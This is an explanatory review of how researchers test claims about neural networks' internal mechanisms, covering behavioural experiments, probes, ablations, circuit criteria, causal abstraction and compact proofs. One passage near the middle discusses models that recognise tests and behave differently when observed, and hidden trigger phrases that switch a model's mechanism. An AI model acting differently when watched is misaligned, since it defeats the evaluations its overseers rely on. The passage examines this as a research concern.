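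When two mechanisms would both produce the behaviour we see, we can favour one only if we know how likely training is to produce each, just as the adder's owner relied on knowing what the workshop made. Those odds depend heavily on details that we can't learn from the behaviour. In the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, someone who knew only that a one-layer transformer added perfectly, and guessed that it arranged the numbers in clear circles, would have been wrong about two times in three. (That figure covers only how the networks represent the numbers they receive, so some networks without clear circles might still have added them in a similar way.) Knowing the network's width and the strength of its attention would have helped to predict its method. For the picture-drawing networks, the odds depended on whether people had bred them or gradient descent had trained them, and on whether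 the training rewarded regular activations.

Two networks are most likely to share a mechanism when they have the same design and training, and agree on many inputs that neither saw in training, so neither can simply have memorised the answers. A shared mechanism is also more likely if the task has few efficient solutions and the training favours efficient ones. Nanda's networks learned the general method only when the training discouraged large weights or restrained the network in a similar way. Even then, the mechanisms may be only approximately alike. We might expect a new network of the same kind to use circles, but not necessarily the same five circles.

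Inferring a network's mechanism from its design and training alone is risky, because the BERT copies shared nearly everything and still learned different strategies. Researchers therefore have to look inside many similar networks to find out how much their mechanisms vary. If nearly all of them use the same mechanism, the next network's behaviour can be good evidence that it does too.

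## What can behavioural experiments show about a network's mechanism?

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 3, A becomes D. Anyone who understands the rule can use any shift. But *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) describes experiments in which a language model did well with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, and much worse with others. The model also had trouble encoding messages in a cipher that it could decode.

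Decoding a shift of 3 is the same operation as encoding with a shift of 23, so a program that counted along the alphabet would do both equally well. The results therefore count against a mechanism that moves each letter the required number of places. They fit better with one that depends on how often text like the output appeared in the training data, since decoding produces ordinary English and encoding produces gibberish.

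The experimenters learned this without looking inside the model, by choosing inputs for which the two mechanisms would give different outputs. Behavioural study is strongest when researchers can design tests like this.

### The case for studying behaviour

Holtzman and Tan think researchers undervalue behavioural experiments because they confuse prompt science with prompt engineering. Prompt engineering is the search for wording that gets better results from a model. Prompt science uses a model's inputs to discover and confirm regularities in its outputs, and its claims can be proved wrong. For example, researchers found that adding "let's think step by step" to maths problems made models' answers more accurate, which helped lead to models trained to reason at length. Experimenters also have an advantage over psychologists because they can change one word and rerun the test on the same model.

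In Marr's terms, Holtzman and Tan think prompting is best at showing what a model computes and why, while studying weights and activations is best at showing how the network implements it. They expect the two approaches to meet at the level of the algorithm. They say that interpretability has so far largely confirmed hypotheses researchers already had. This seems too harsh, because researchers found the circles a network uses for modular addition by examining its weights and activations, and its correct answers did not reveal that it used them.

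Williams and colleagues object to contrasting behavioural and mechanistic study, partly because mechanistic researchers already depend on behaviour. When these researchers switch off part of a network, they usually judge the effect by how the network's outputs change. They also use behaviour to identify what needs explaining, and odd errors, like those with the ciphers, can help them rule out proposed mechanisms.

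Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that findings from inside a network can be hard to interpret without observing the network's behaviour in many contexts. One of their examples is the search for beliefs in language models, which often uses a probe, a small separate classifier trained to predict something from a network's activations. The training data might include the activations for "China is bigger than the Vatican", labelled "true", and for "Russia is smaller than Hungary", labelled "false". One probe trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones, so it had learned to detect something other than truth. Later probes did better, though researchers still disagree about whether models use the information these probes find.

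Even a perfect probe might not distinguish believing a statement from accepting it. A defence lawyer can accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. The lawyer may behave the same way in court either way, but one who doesn't believe it might refuse to lend the client money. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to test whether a model keeps treating the statement as true when they vary the evidence, the practical stakes, the wording, the earlier conversation and the tools the model can use.

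Comparing a model's behaviour across contexts is a sensible way to find out what kind of state it is in, because belief and acceptance differ in how they change from one context to another. It doesn't show which activations carry that state. Researchers could also record activations in the same contexts, so the argument is a better reason to vary the contexts than to study only behaviour. Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods have a place.

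### Directions through Manhattan

A network that gives good directions might have learned a map of the city, or it might have learned which turns usually follow each other. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested only a network's outputs to try to find out which it had learned.

In a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, a move is legal if the column isn't full. A program that picks a column at random, without keeping track of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. So when a test is this easy, an almost perfect record of legal moves is weak evidence that a program keeps track of the board.

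For the main experiment, the researchers used the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wrote each route as its start and destination followed by directions such as "east, north, north", and trained transformers to predict the next direction. One transformer learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly altered street lengths, and a third from 91 million random walks.

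The researchers then compared possible continuations, as in the Myhill–Nerode theorem. A network with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, and different continuations after routes that lead to different places. The table gives the main scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Routes used in training | Next direction is legal | Probe finds the current intersection | Same place, same continuations | Different places, correct differences found |
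|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest path for 97 per cent of new journeys. But when two routes led to the same place, it allowed the same continuations for both only a tenth of the time.

This incoherence had practical effects. The researchers forced detours by sometimes replacing a network's chosen direction with another legal one. When they replaced 1 per cent of directions, the shortest-route network's share of valid journeys fell from 99 per cent to about two thirds, and when they replaced 10 per cent, it fell below a tenth. The random-walk network still completed 97 per cent of its journeys when they replaced half its directions at random.

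The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's directions. It included streets that ran in impossible directions and would have needed flyovers. To check whether occasional errors could have caused this, they added errors at the same rate to directions from the true map, and got a much more accurate drawing. The network may not contain the strange map, though, because the researchers had to force its directions into the form of a map.

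In this case, behavioural tests showed that the network's outputs often differed for the same taxi position and destination, so an accurate map could not have been the only thing determining them. The probe results alone might have suggested that the network was following a map, because the probe could usually find the taxi's position in the activations. We can learn much less from the experiment about what the networks did instead.

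### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applied to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law.

Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Correct predictions alone couldn't show whether the model used forces or only the shapes of orbits, so the researchers trained it further on a small amount of data from a new task and examined how it generalised. They called this test an inductive bias probe. A model that had already learned gravity should need only a few examples to work out the force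 on a planet.

When the researchers gave the network 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its answers. Newton's law is

$$F\propto\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. From five samples of solar systems, the program got five different formulas. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), in which the distance makes no difference. When the researchers repeated the exercise with a simpler model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

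The strange formulas only summarise the network's answers, as Balmer's formula summarised the wavelengths of light from hydrogen. We shouldn't take the formulas as descriptions of the network's calculations. But the answers do show that the network wasn't applying one correct law of gravity to the new task.

A similar test gave a more positive result for the board game Othello. Vafa and colleagues took networks that could already predict moves and trained them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often had pieces in the wrong places but allowed exactly the same moves as the true boards. This suggests that the networks grouped positions largely by which moves were possible next. So behaviour can sometimes show which differences between inputs a network tracks and which it ignores.

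The orbit result may be largely due to how the network received its data. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Kepler to Newton* that the network read each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols and had to learn which symbols stood for nearby places. They found that it had learned this only roughly, which would make distances, and therefore forces, hard to calculate.

Researchers trained new transformers on simple orbits, using ordinary numbers for the coordinates and adding noise to the training data. When a network had access to the last 100 positions, probes of its activations recovered the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the forces with an R² of only about 0.9. When it had access to just two positions, probes recovered the forces better than the dimensions, with an R² of about 0.999 for the forces.

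Physics suggests why. If the time between positions, Δ*t*, is short, a planet's next position is approximately

$$\mathbf r_{i+1}\approx 2\mathbf r_i-\mathbf r_{i-1}-(\Delta t)^2\,\frac{GM\,\mathbf r_i}{|\mathbf r_i|^3}$$

where **r**ᵢ is its current position relative to the sun, *G* is the gravitational constant and *M* is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of gravity. A network that sees only two positions therefore has good reason to calculate something like a force, while one that sees 100 can fit a curve.

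The network that saw 100 positions also made better long-range predictions, so anyone who chose between the networks on that basis would have picked the one with less accurate forces. Liu and colleagues show that transformers can represent forces if their design encourages it. However, their evidence comes from probes, and the taxi networks show that a network can contain information without using it consistently.

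### What an agent's choices reveal about its world

Competent behaviour can also prove that a system contains certain information. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this for agents that can achieve a wide enough range of goals.

The assumed world has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see the current state and get from any state to any other. An action taken in a given state leads to a given next state with a fixed probability *P*. The agent receives a goal, which may have up to *n* steps and may offer alternatives, and it always makes the same choice in the same situation. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

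Under these assumptions, somebody who can only set goals and observe the agent's choices can estimate every *P*. The estimate, *P̂*, satisfies

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If *P* is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and the agent can handle goals with 101 steps, the error is at most about 0.075. With 10,001 steps, it is at most 0.0075.

In the proof, we offer the agent bets. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70 per cent of pushes. We tell a robot that it can either step left and succeed if the door opens at most *k* times in ten pushes, or step right and succeed if it opens more than *k* times. When *k* is 6, stepping right is better, with a 65 per cent chance of success. When *k* is 7, stepping left is better, with a 62 per cent chance. A robot that always takes the better bet will switch from right to left when *k* goes from 6 to 7, so we can infer that the door opens about seven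 times in ten without pushing it ourselves.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The theorem doesn't extend to agents whose goals concern only the next step. The researchers prove that such an agent can perform its task perfectly even though its choices give no information about the probabilities.

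*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and can't see everything about their surroundings. The agent also needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed. However, an agent that chooses partly at random must achieve more than half the best possible success rate.

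The taxi networks are consistent with the theorem. They could be given only one kind of goal, reaching a destination, and the two trained on shortest routes failed when detours made that goal harder. Testing them only on ordinary journeys would not have justified applying the theorem to them.

The theorem establishes that the information is present, but Richens and colleagues say it doesn't show how an agent uses its model of the world. An enormous table that lists the right move for every goal and every sequence of past events would satisfy the assumptions, and we could work out the door's probability from its entries. But the probability wouldn't be written anywhere in the table, and an agent using the table would just look up each move. An agent that calculated its moves from stored probabilities could make all the same choices. Changing one stored probability would affect its choices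 for many goals, whereas changing one entry in the table would affect a choice for only one goal.

### Predicting activations from the data

For some networks, researchers have predicted a pattern in the activations before looking for it. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues started with the process that generated a network's training data and worked out what an ideal predictor would have to track.

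One of their example processes produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Someone who starts reading in the middle doesn't know where in the cycle they are, but can work out the probability of each position from the digits they have read.

| Digits seen | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the random digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
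| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row is a belief state. If η is the current row of probabilities, seeing a digit *x* changes it to

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}$$

where the matrix *T*⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of producing *x* and moving from each stage of the cycle to each other stage. Dividing by the total (**1** is a column of ones) makes the new probabilities add up to one.

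In the first, third and fourth rows, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A reader predicting only that digit could treat these rows as the same. But the rows lead to different predictions later, so a reader who must keep predicting has a reason to remember the difference.

Three probabilities that add up to one can be drawn as a point in a triangle. For a more complicated process, Mess3, the points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern with similar detail at ever smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences from this process and recorded the 64 activations in its final layer. They then found the weighted sums of those activations that came closest to the three probabilities. Plotting these sums reproduced the fractal.

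The researchers tested whether the method could produce any picture at all, since it had 64 numbers to combine. They fitted the weights on 20 per cent of the data, and the pattern still appeared in the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The pattern also emerged gradually during training.

Another process produced two random digits and then a third that depended on whether the first two matched. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit. The distances between activations matched the distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched the distances between next-digit predictions (R² = 0.31). The activations therefore contained information that didn't affect the network's next prediction. The researchers found the full pattern only when they combined the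 activations from all layers.

Perfect prediction doesn't guarantee this pattern. In theory, an ideal network that carries forward only a single running state must keep every difference that could affect later outputs. A transformer can reread all its earlier inputs, so the same argument doesn't straightforwardly apply. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that predicts the second process perfectly, even though weighted sums of its activations don't give the beliefs. The prediction about activations therefore depended on what training usually produces, as well as on the task.

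The 2024 experiments also left open how the networks updated their beliefs and whether they used them to make predictions. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes a way that attention could update the beliefs and compares it with what transformers do. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) adds two tests. The internal states that researchers identify must follow one another in the right pattern, and changing those states must alter the network's predictions as expected.

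These networks were tiny, and their data came from processes with three to five hidden states. There is less evidence from large language models. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a search of large pretrained models for triangles like these and their higher-dimensional equivalents. Only one candidate passed both a prediction test and an intervention test. Some of the others could have been false positives, because separate signals that each respond to a different range of inputs can form the same shape without representing any mixture of beliefs.

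Researchers can use behavioural results to decide what to look for inside a network. In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026), behavioural results led the researchers to ask whether networks track a hidden cause behind the data. They then found a value inside the networks that indicated which conclusion the evidence favoured.

### Tests that nobody runs, and tests that a model recognises

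A diagnostic experiment can only decide between mechanisms that somebody has thought of, and only if it tests an input on which they would produce different outputs. The taxi networks seemed excellent until researchers tested them with detours. A language model could similarly handle most prompts with one mechanism but switch to another when a prompt contains a rare phrase. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of ten items, so testers who don't already suspect the phrase are unlikely to find it by chance.

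Choosing better inputs may not be enough if the model can detect that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. The prompt itself may reveal the test, even though a fresh copy of a model has no memory of earlier ones. Holtzman and Tan say that language models "do not suffer from observer effects", but Friedman and Duede warn that models may change their behaviour when they detect observation. Barez and colleagues judge that standard behavioural safety measures are not robust against models that only appear to share their developers' aims. If a model does act differently in tests, further tests that it can recognise will provide evidence only about how it behaves when tested.

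## What would show that an account of a network's inside is correct?

Access to a network's internals doesn't guarantee a correct account of them. Jonas and Kording could record or remove any transistor in a processor, yet standard methods still gave misleading results about how it worked. Researchers have therefore proposed tests for claims about a neural network's internals. The weakest tests only check what information the activations contain, and a false account can easily pass them. In stronger tests, researchers change the network and compare the result with the account's prediction.

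### Decoding information from activations

If a probe accurately predicts something from a network's activations, the information is there in a form the probe can extract. The network may still not use it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, give the example of a network that adds three numbers through three middle units:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&1&1\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

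The middle units compute *a* + *b*, *a* + *b* + *c* and *c*. The output unit multiplies the first and third units by zero, so the answer does not depend on the first unit's value. A probe can still read *a* + *b* perfectly from that unit, which makes it seem that the network gets its answer by adding *a* and *b* first.

Trained networks can also contain information they don't use. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT to judge how two sentences are related. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". Probes could decode the relation between the sentences' object phrases at nearly every place they tested. But when they swapped activations between inputs, only a few of those places affected the answer as they would if the network used that relation there.

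Barez and colleagues warn that a probe for parts of speech may instead be detecting word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. A probe's failure isn't conclusive either, because a simple probe can miss information that the network uses.

### Removing parts

To find out whether a network uses a part, researchers can remove it. In practice, they replace the part's activation with zero, with its average or with its value on another input, and let the rest of the network run as usual. If *M* is the network's average performance on a task, Barez and colleagues define the necessity and sufficiency of a set of parts *S* as

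$$\text{necessity}=1-\frac{M(\text{without }S)}{M(\text{intact})}\qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency}=\frac{M(S\text{ alone})}{M(\text{intact})}$$

Researchers test *S* alone by replacing the activations of everything outside it. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing both scores with those of random sets of the same size, because removing enough of any network will damage it.

They also measure specificity, which is how much changing *S* affects one task, as a share of its total effect on that task and several others. If removing a transistor stopped all three games that Jonas and Kording studied, that transistor would score only a third for *Donkey Kong*. Good scores on all three measures would show that the parts matter mainly to this task and can do most of it by themselves, but not what each part does.

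### Three tests of a circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and three colleagues proposed what became the standard tests for circuits. They studied how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right answer is "Mary".

Their circuit is a set of attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, and others pass on where it appeared. Heads that the researchers called name movers then attend to the other name and copy it to the output. They measured performance by *F*, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one, averaged over examples.

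A circuit *C* is faithful if it performs like the whole model *M* when the rest of the model is switched off, so that |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small, where *F* is the performance score. The whole model scored 3.56 and the difference was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87 per cent of the model's score.

Faithfulness isn't enough because a network may have more than one circuit for the same job. Suppose it contains two identical circuits and gives the right answer if either works. Someone who found only one would have a perfectly faithful circuit but would wrongly predict that removing it stops the network from giving the right answer. GPT-2 has similar redundancy. Switching off all its name mover heads reduced performance by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over.

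They therefore also required completeness. For every subset *K* of the circuit, removing *K* should have similar effects on the circuit and on the whole model, so that

$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

is small. There are too many subsets to test them all. The circuit did well when the researchers removed random sets of heads or all the heads of one type. But when they searched for the worst subsets, they found some with a difference of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original score. These subsets usually mixed several types of head, and the researchers couldn't explain them.

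The third test, minimality, checks for unnecessary parts. For each head *v*, there should be some set *K* such that removing *v* as well as *K* makes a substantial difference:

$$|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$$

Testing each head after removing others prevents a backup head from masking its contribution. Every head in the circuit made a difference of at least 1 per cent of the model's score, which is a low bar.

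A simpler circuit without the backup heads performed within 0.1 of the whole model, so it was more faithful than the full circuit. But removing random sets of heads showed that it was less complete, which is why the tests have to be used together.

Newer work has run into the same difficulties. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies the three tests to the way language models learn a task from examples in the prompt. A circuit of 79 heads kept about 60 per cent of the model's margin in favour of the right label. A larger circuit of 189 heads did better than the intact model, so something outside the circuit must normally hold the model back, and an account of the circuit leaves it out. An explanation that involves 189 heads is also hard to call minimal.

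A circuit may also work only on the kind of input used to find it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports tests of small, automatically discovered circuits on variations of the John and Mary task. One circuit found using sentences about two people had a faithfulness score of 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences about three people.

### Causal abstraction

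A circuit can pass all three tests even if researchers are wrong about what its parts compute. Causal abstraction also tests claims about what the parts compute. It starts with a simple algorithm that researchers think the network carries out, such as *s* = *a* + *b* followed by *y* = *s* + *c*. An alignment then matches each variable in the algorithm with a separate group of units and specifies how to translate their activations into the variable's value. In the left-first adder, *s* matches the first middle unit.

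The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

$$\tau\big(N_i(x)\big)=A_{\omega(i)}\big(\delta(x)\big)$$

for every input *x* and every intervention *i* on the matched units. Here *N*ᵢ(*x*) is the state of the network after the intervention, and the right-hand side is the state of the algorithm after the corresponding intervention ω(*i*). The functions δ and τ translate the network's inputs and states into the algorithm's. In other words, changing the network and then translating should give the same result as translating first and then changing the algorithm. This turns Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement into something researchers can test.

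*Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the general theory, describes three ways to simplify a network into an algorithm: leaving out variables, merging variables, and merging the values a variable can take. The network can therefore have many states for each state of the algorithm, whereas Buller's test for strong equivalence allows only one. The rescaled adder still counts as adding *a* and *b* first, because the translation from network to algorithm can halve its doubled activation.

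Researchers can't try every possible activation, and an arbitrary one might never occur in normal use. Geiger and colleagues therefore use activations that the network produces on other inputs. In an interchange intervention, they run the network on a source input, record the activation of the matched units, and insert it into the same units while the network processes a different input, the base.

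Suppose someone claims that both of our adders compute *a* + *b* first. We test this with 1, 2, 3 as the base input and 4, 5, 7 as the source input. If the claim is correct, replacing the base's *a* + *b* with the source's should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. But in the right-first adder, the unit that supposedly holds *a* + *b* actually holds *b* + *c*.

| | Left-first adder | Right-first adder |
|---|---|---|
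| Middle layer on 1, 2, 3 | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Middle layer on 4, 5, 7 | 9, 7 | 4, 12 |
| Middle layer after the swap | 9, 3 | 1, 12 |
| Output | 12 | 13 |

The right-first adder answers 13, so the claim is false for it. No ordinary test on non-negative numbers could have shown this.

A single swap can mislead, however. If the source were 4, 5, 6, which Geiger and colleagues use in their own illustration, both adders would answer 12. With *a′*, *b′* and *c′* as the source, the claim predicts *a′* + *b′* + *c*, while the right-first adder gives *a* + *b′* + *c′*. These are equal whenever *a′* − *a* = *c′* − *c*. Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

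$$\text{IIA}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,x')\in D}\mathbf 1\big[N_{L\leftarrow x'}(x)=A_{X\leftarrow x'}(x)\big]$$

*D* is the set of pairs of base *x* and source *x′*. Each term in the sum is 1 if a swap at location *L* in the network gives the same output as the same swap of variable *X* in the algorithm, and 0 otherwise. If all the inputs are random digits from 0 to 9, the claim scores 100 per cent on the left-first adder and 6.7 per cent on the right-first one. Matching *a* + *b* with the other middle unit, or with both, raises the right-first score to only 10 per cent.

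Swaps that should leave the answer unchanged are useful too. The input 2, 1, 9 has the same *a* + *b* as 1, 2, 3, so inserting its intermediate sum into the run on 1, 2, 3 has no effect on the left-first adder, but it changes the right-first adder's answer from 6 to 11. In causal scrubbing, researchers systematically make replacements that shouldn't matter if their account is right. Swapping the value of a unit that the network ignores would also leave the answer unchanged, so Geiger and colleagues reported success rates for swaps that should change it.

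*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that took two true-or-false inputs and answered all four combinations correctly. The proposed algorithm had two intermediate variables, so there were 32 possible swaps. The network gave the wrong result for six of them, an interchange score of 81.25 per cent. Further training on the swaps raised the score to 100 per cent without changing the network's answers to the four ordinary inputs.

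Partial scores are normal in larger networks and can be hard to interpret. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, 2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without mistakes. They tested which sums each of its 12 layers contained. Because a variable may be spread over many units, they searched for combinations of activations to swap instead of single units.

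Up to layer 4, the network held the three numbers separately. By layer 11, it held only the total. In between, all three partial sums had intermediate scores, and the network was neither a clean left-first adder nor a clean right-first one. The sum of the first two numbers scored highest. The network reads from left to right, so it can combine the first two numbers before it sees the third.

One hypothesis, which Pîslar and colleagues call the trivial model, scored 100 per cent in every layer. It was only that the layer contains enough information to produce the total, which is true of any layer the answer must pass through. A perfect score is therefore impressive only if the proposed algorithm specifies intermediate steps, and a more specific algorithm has more ways to fail.

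An account with a score of 70 per cent may be mostly right or completely misleading. Some researchers therefore suggest using different algorithms for different inputs. In a logic task with 64 inputs, two hypotheses each had a perfect score on at most half the inputs, but a combination covered 75 per cent. This is more precise than an average score. However, the researchers assigned inputs to algorithms according to which swaps worked, so the same swaps are weak evidence that the network divides its inputs in that way.

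Scores based on a sample of swaps are also uncertain. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) develops a way to evaluate such causal claims that stays statistically valid no matter when researchers stop testing.

### Replacing a part with a description of it

Researchers can also replace part of a network with their own description of it. Nanda's group did this with their trigonometric formulas for modular addition, and the network stayed just as accurate. If the formulas had left out anything important, the later steps would probably have gone wrong.

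For descriptions that only partly work, Barez and colleagues measure the share of the lost performance that the replacement restores:

$$\text{loss recovery}=\frac{L_{\text{replaced}}-L_{\text{removed}}}{L_{\text{original}}-L_{\text{removed}}}$$

Suppose a network's loss is 2, rises to 6 when researchers remove a part, and falls to 3 when they insert their description in its place. The description recovers 75 per cent of the lost performance. If a harsher way of removing the part had raised the loss to 10, the same description would score 87.5 per cent, so the figure means little unless we know how the researchers removed the part.

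Successfully replacing units with a description of what they compute shows that the description is good enough for the rest of the network to work on the inputs tested. It doesn't necessarily show exactly what the original units compute. For example, the formulas Nanda's group gave for units in modular addition networks passed this test, but McCracken and colleagues later described the units in such networks differently.

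### Predicting mistakes

An account is more convincing if it correctly predicts mistakes that nobody had noticed. GPT-2 completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary", using a circuit that detects which name occurs twice. Wang's group therefore expected more errors if both names occurred twice. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one, the share of cases in which the model rated the wrong name as more likely rose from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. Adding a sentence about John instead lowered it to 0.4 per cent, so the extra length did not cause the errors.

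This supports the account, but the researchers admit that someone could have found the failure without the account. They also couldn't fully explain the failure, because some heads attended to the second "Mary", which wasn't in the sentences they originally studied.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues made more detailed predictions by training networks that are easier to understand (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). They forced most weights to be zero during training, so that only about 1 in 1,000 were nonzero in the sparsest networks. The networks learned to predict Python code, and the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. Replacing everything outside a circuit with averages preserved its performance, while removing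 the circuit severely damaged the network.

One circuit closes quoted text with the matching kind of quotation mark. It has 12 nodes (units or similar small parts) and nine connections, few enough for a person to check every step. An early layer detects the opening mark and whether it is single or double, and an attention head then copies the type to the end.

Another circuit determines whether the network closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding text, and closes two brackets if the average is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets among ten symbols give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1, so the network gets both right. But if the list with two brackets grows to 20 symbols, its average falls to 0.1 and the network should wrongly close only one. A stray opening bracket in an earlier comment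 should cause the opposite mistake by raising the average for a list that needs only one closing bracket.

Gao and colleagues found both mistakes in the sparse network. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary networks of similar ability. This suggests that those networks may count brackets in a similar way, but long lists could cause errors for other reasons. The evidence for the mechanism is stronger in the sparse network because its errors varied with the strength of the averaged signal.

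A 2026 follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in such networks can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary networks. But sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the best models. They have also trained sparse networks to imitate the layers of an ordinary one, so that a change in the sparse network produces a corresponding change in the ordinary one. In early tests, switching a sparse network's signal from double to single quotes made the ordinary network much more likely to use a single quote.

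### Testing the methods on known networks

Usually nobody knows a trained network's algorithm, so researchers can't check whether an interpretation method has found the right one. They can test the method on a network they designed. The two adders would make a simple test, because a method that gives the same order of addition for both must be wrong about at least one of them.

Geiger and colleagues used such networks to find the limits of other methods. The adder with the unused *a* + *b* unit shows that probes can't establish whether a network uses the information they find. They also built a network that adds four numbers, in which one middle unit adds the first two and another adds the last two. On the input 3, 4, 5, 2, both units have the value 7, and integrated gradients, a method that scores how much each part contributes to the output, gives both a score of 7. These scores are correct,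 but they don't reveal which numbers each unit adds.

Researchers can test a method for explaining networks on one whose mechanism they already know. They can set the network's weights by hand, or train it until swapping its activations between inputs has the same effect on its output as the corresponding swap in a chosen algorithm. Training produces networks more like the ones researchers want to understand. Jonas and Kording ran a similar test for neuroscience, applying its methods to a processor whose workings were already known.

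If a method fails on a network whose algorithm is known, it is unreliable for that kind of network. But it may pass that test and still fail on a language model, where many tasks share the same units and the algorithm may be one nobody would think to design. Barez and colleagues list several benchmarks for more realistic models, such as MIB, which compares methods for finding circuits and variables. Researchers usually have to judge methods on those models by the effects of interventions, because they don't know the true algorithm.

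### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

All these tests sample from the possible inputs or interventions. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead proved how accurate a network must be over every possible input. They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

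They all used the same basic method. A single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by one, then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to the attention they receive. For 40, 39, 39 and 39, the head gives 53 per cent of its attention to 40, which is enough to make 40 the output.

The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every input and count the correct answers. This gives an exact figure, but the proof is extremely long and requires no knowledge of the inside. Knowing how the network works makes shorter proofs possible. For example, this network's attention head takes a weighted average, so a mixture of wrong numbers can't interfere with the correct answer more than several copies of the most distracting one. Researchers can therefore check only inputs with at most three different numbers and draw conclusions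 about the rest.

Using the fact that attention depends mainly on a number's size makes the proofs shorter still. Whatever the account leaves out counts as error, and the proof has to hold even if that error always takes its most harmful possible value. The proof remains valid, but it guarantees a lower accuracy.

| What the proof uses | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy | Quantities left unexplained |
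|---|---|---|---|
| Every input and output | 141 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| Separate paths for attention and copying | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also, larger numbers get more attention | 2.1 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Also, a simple approximation of the attention pattern | 4.2 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |

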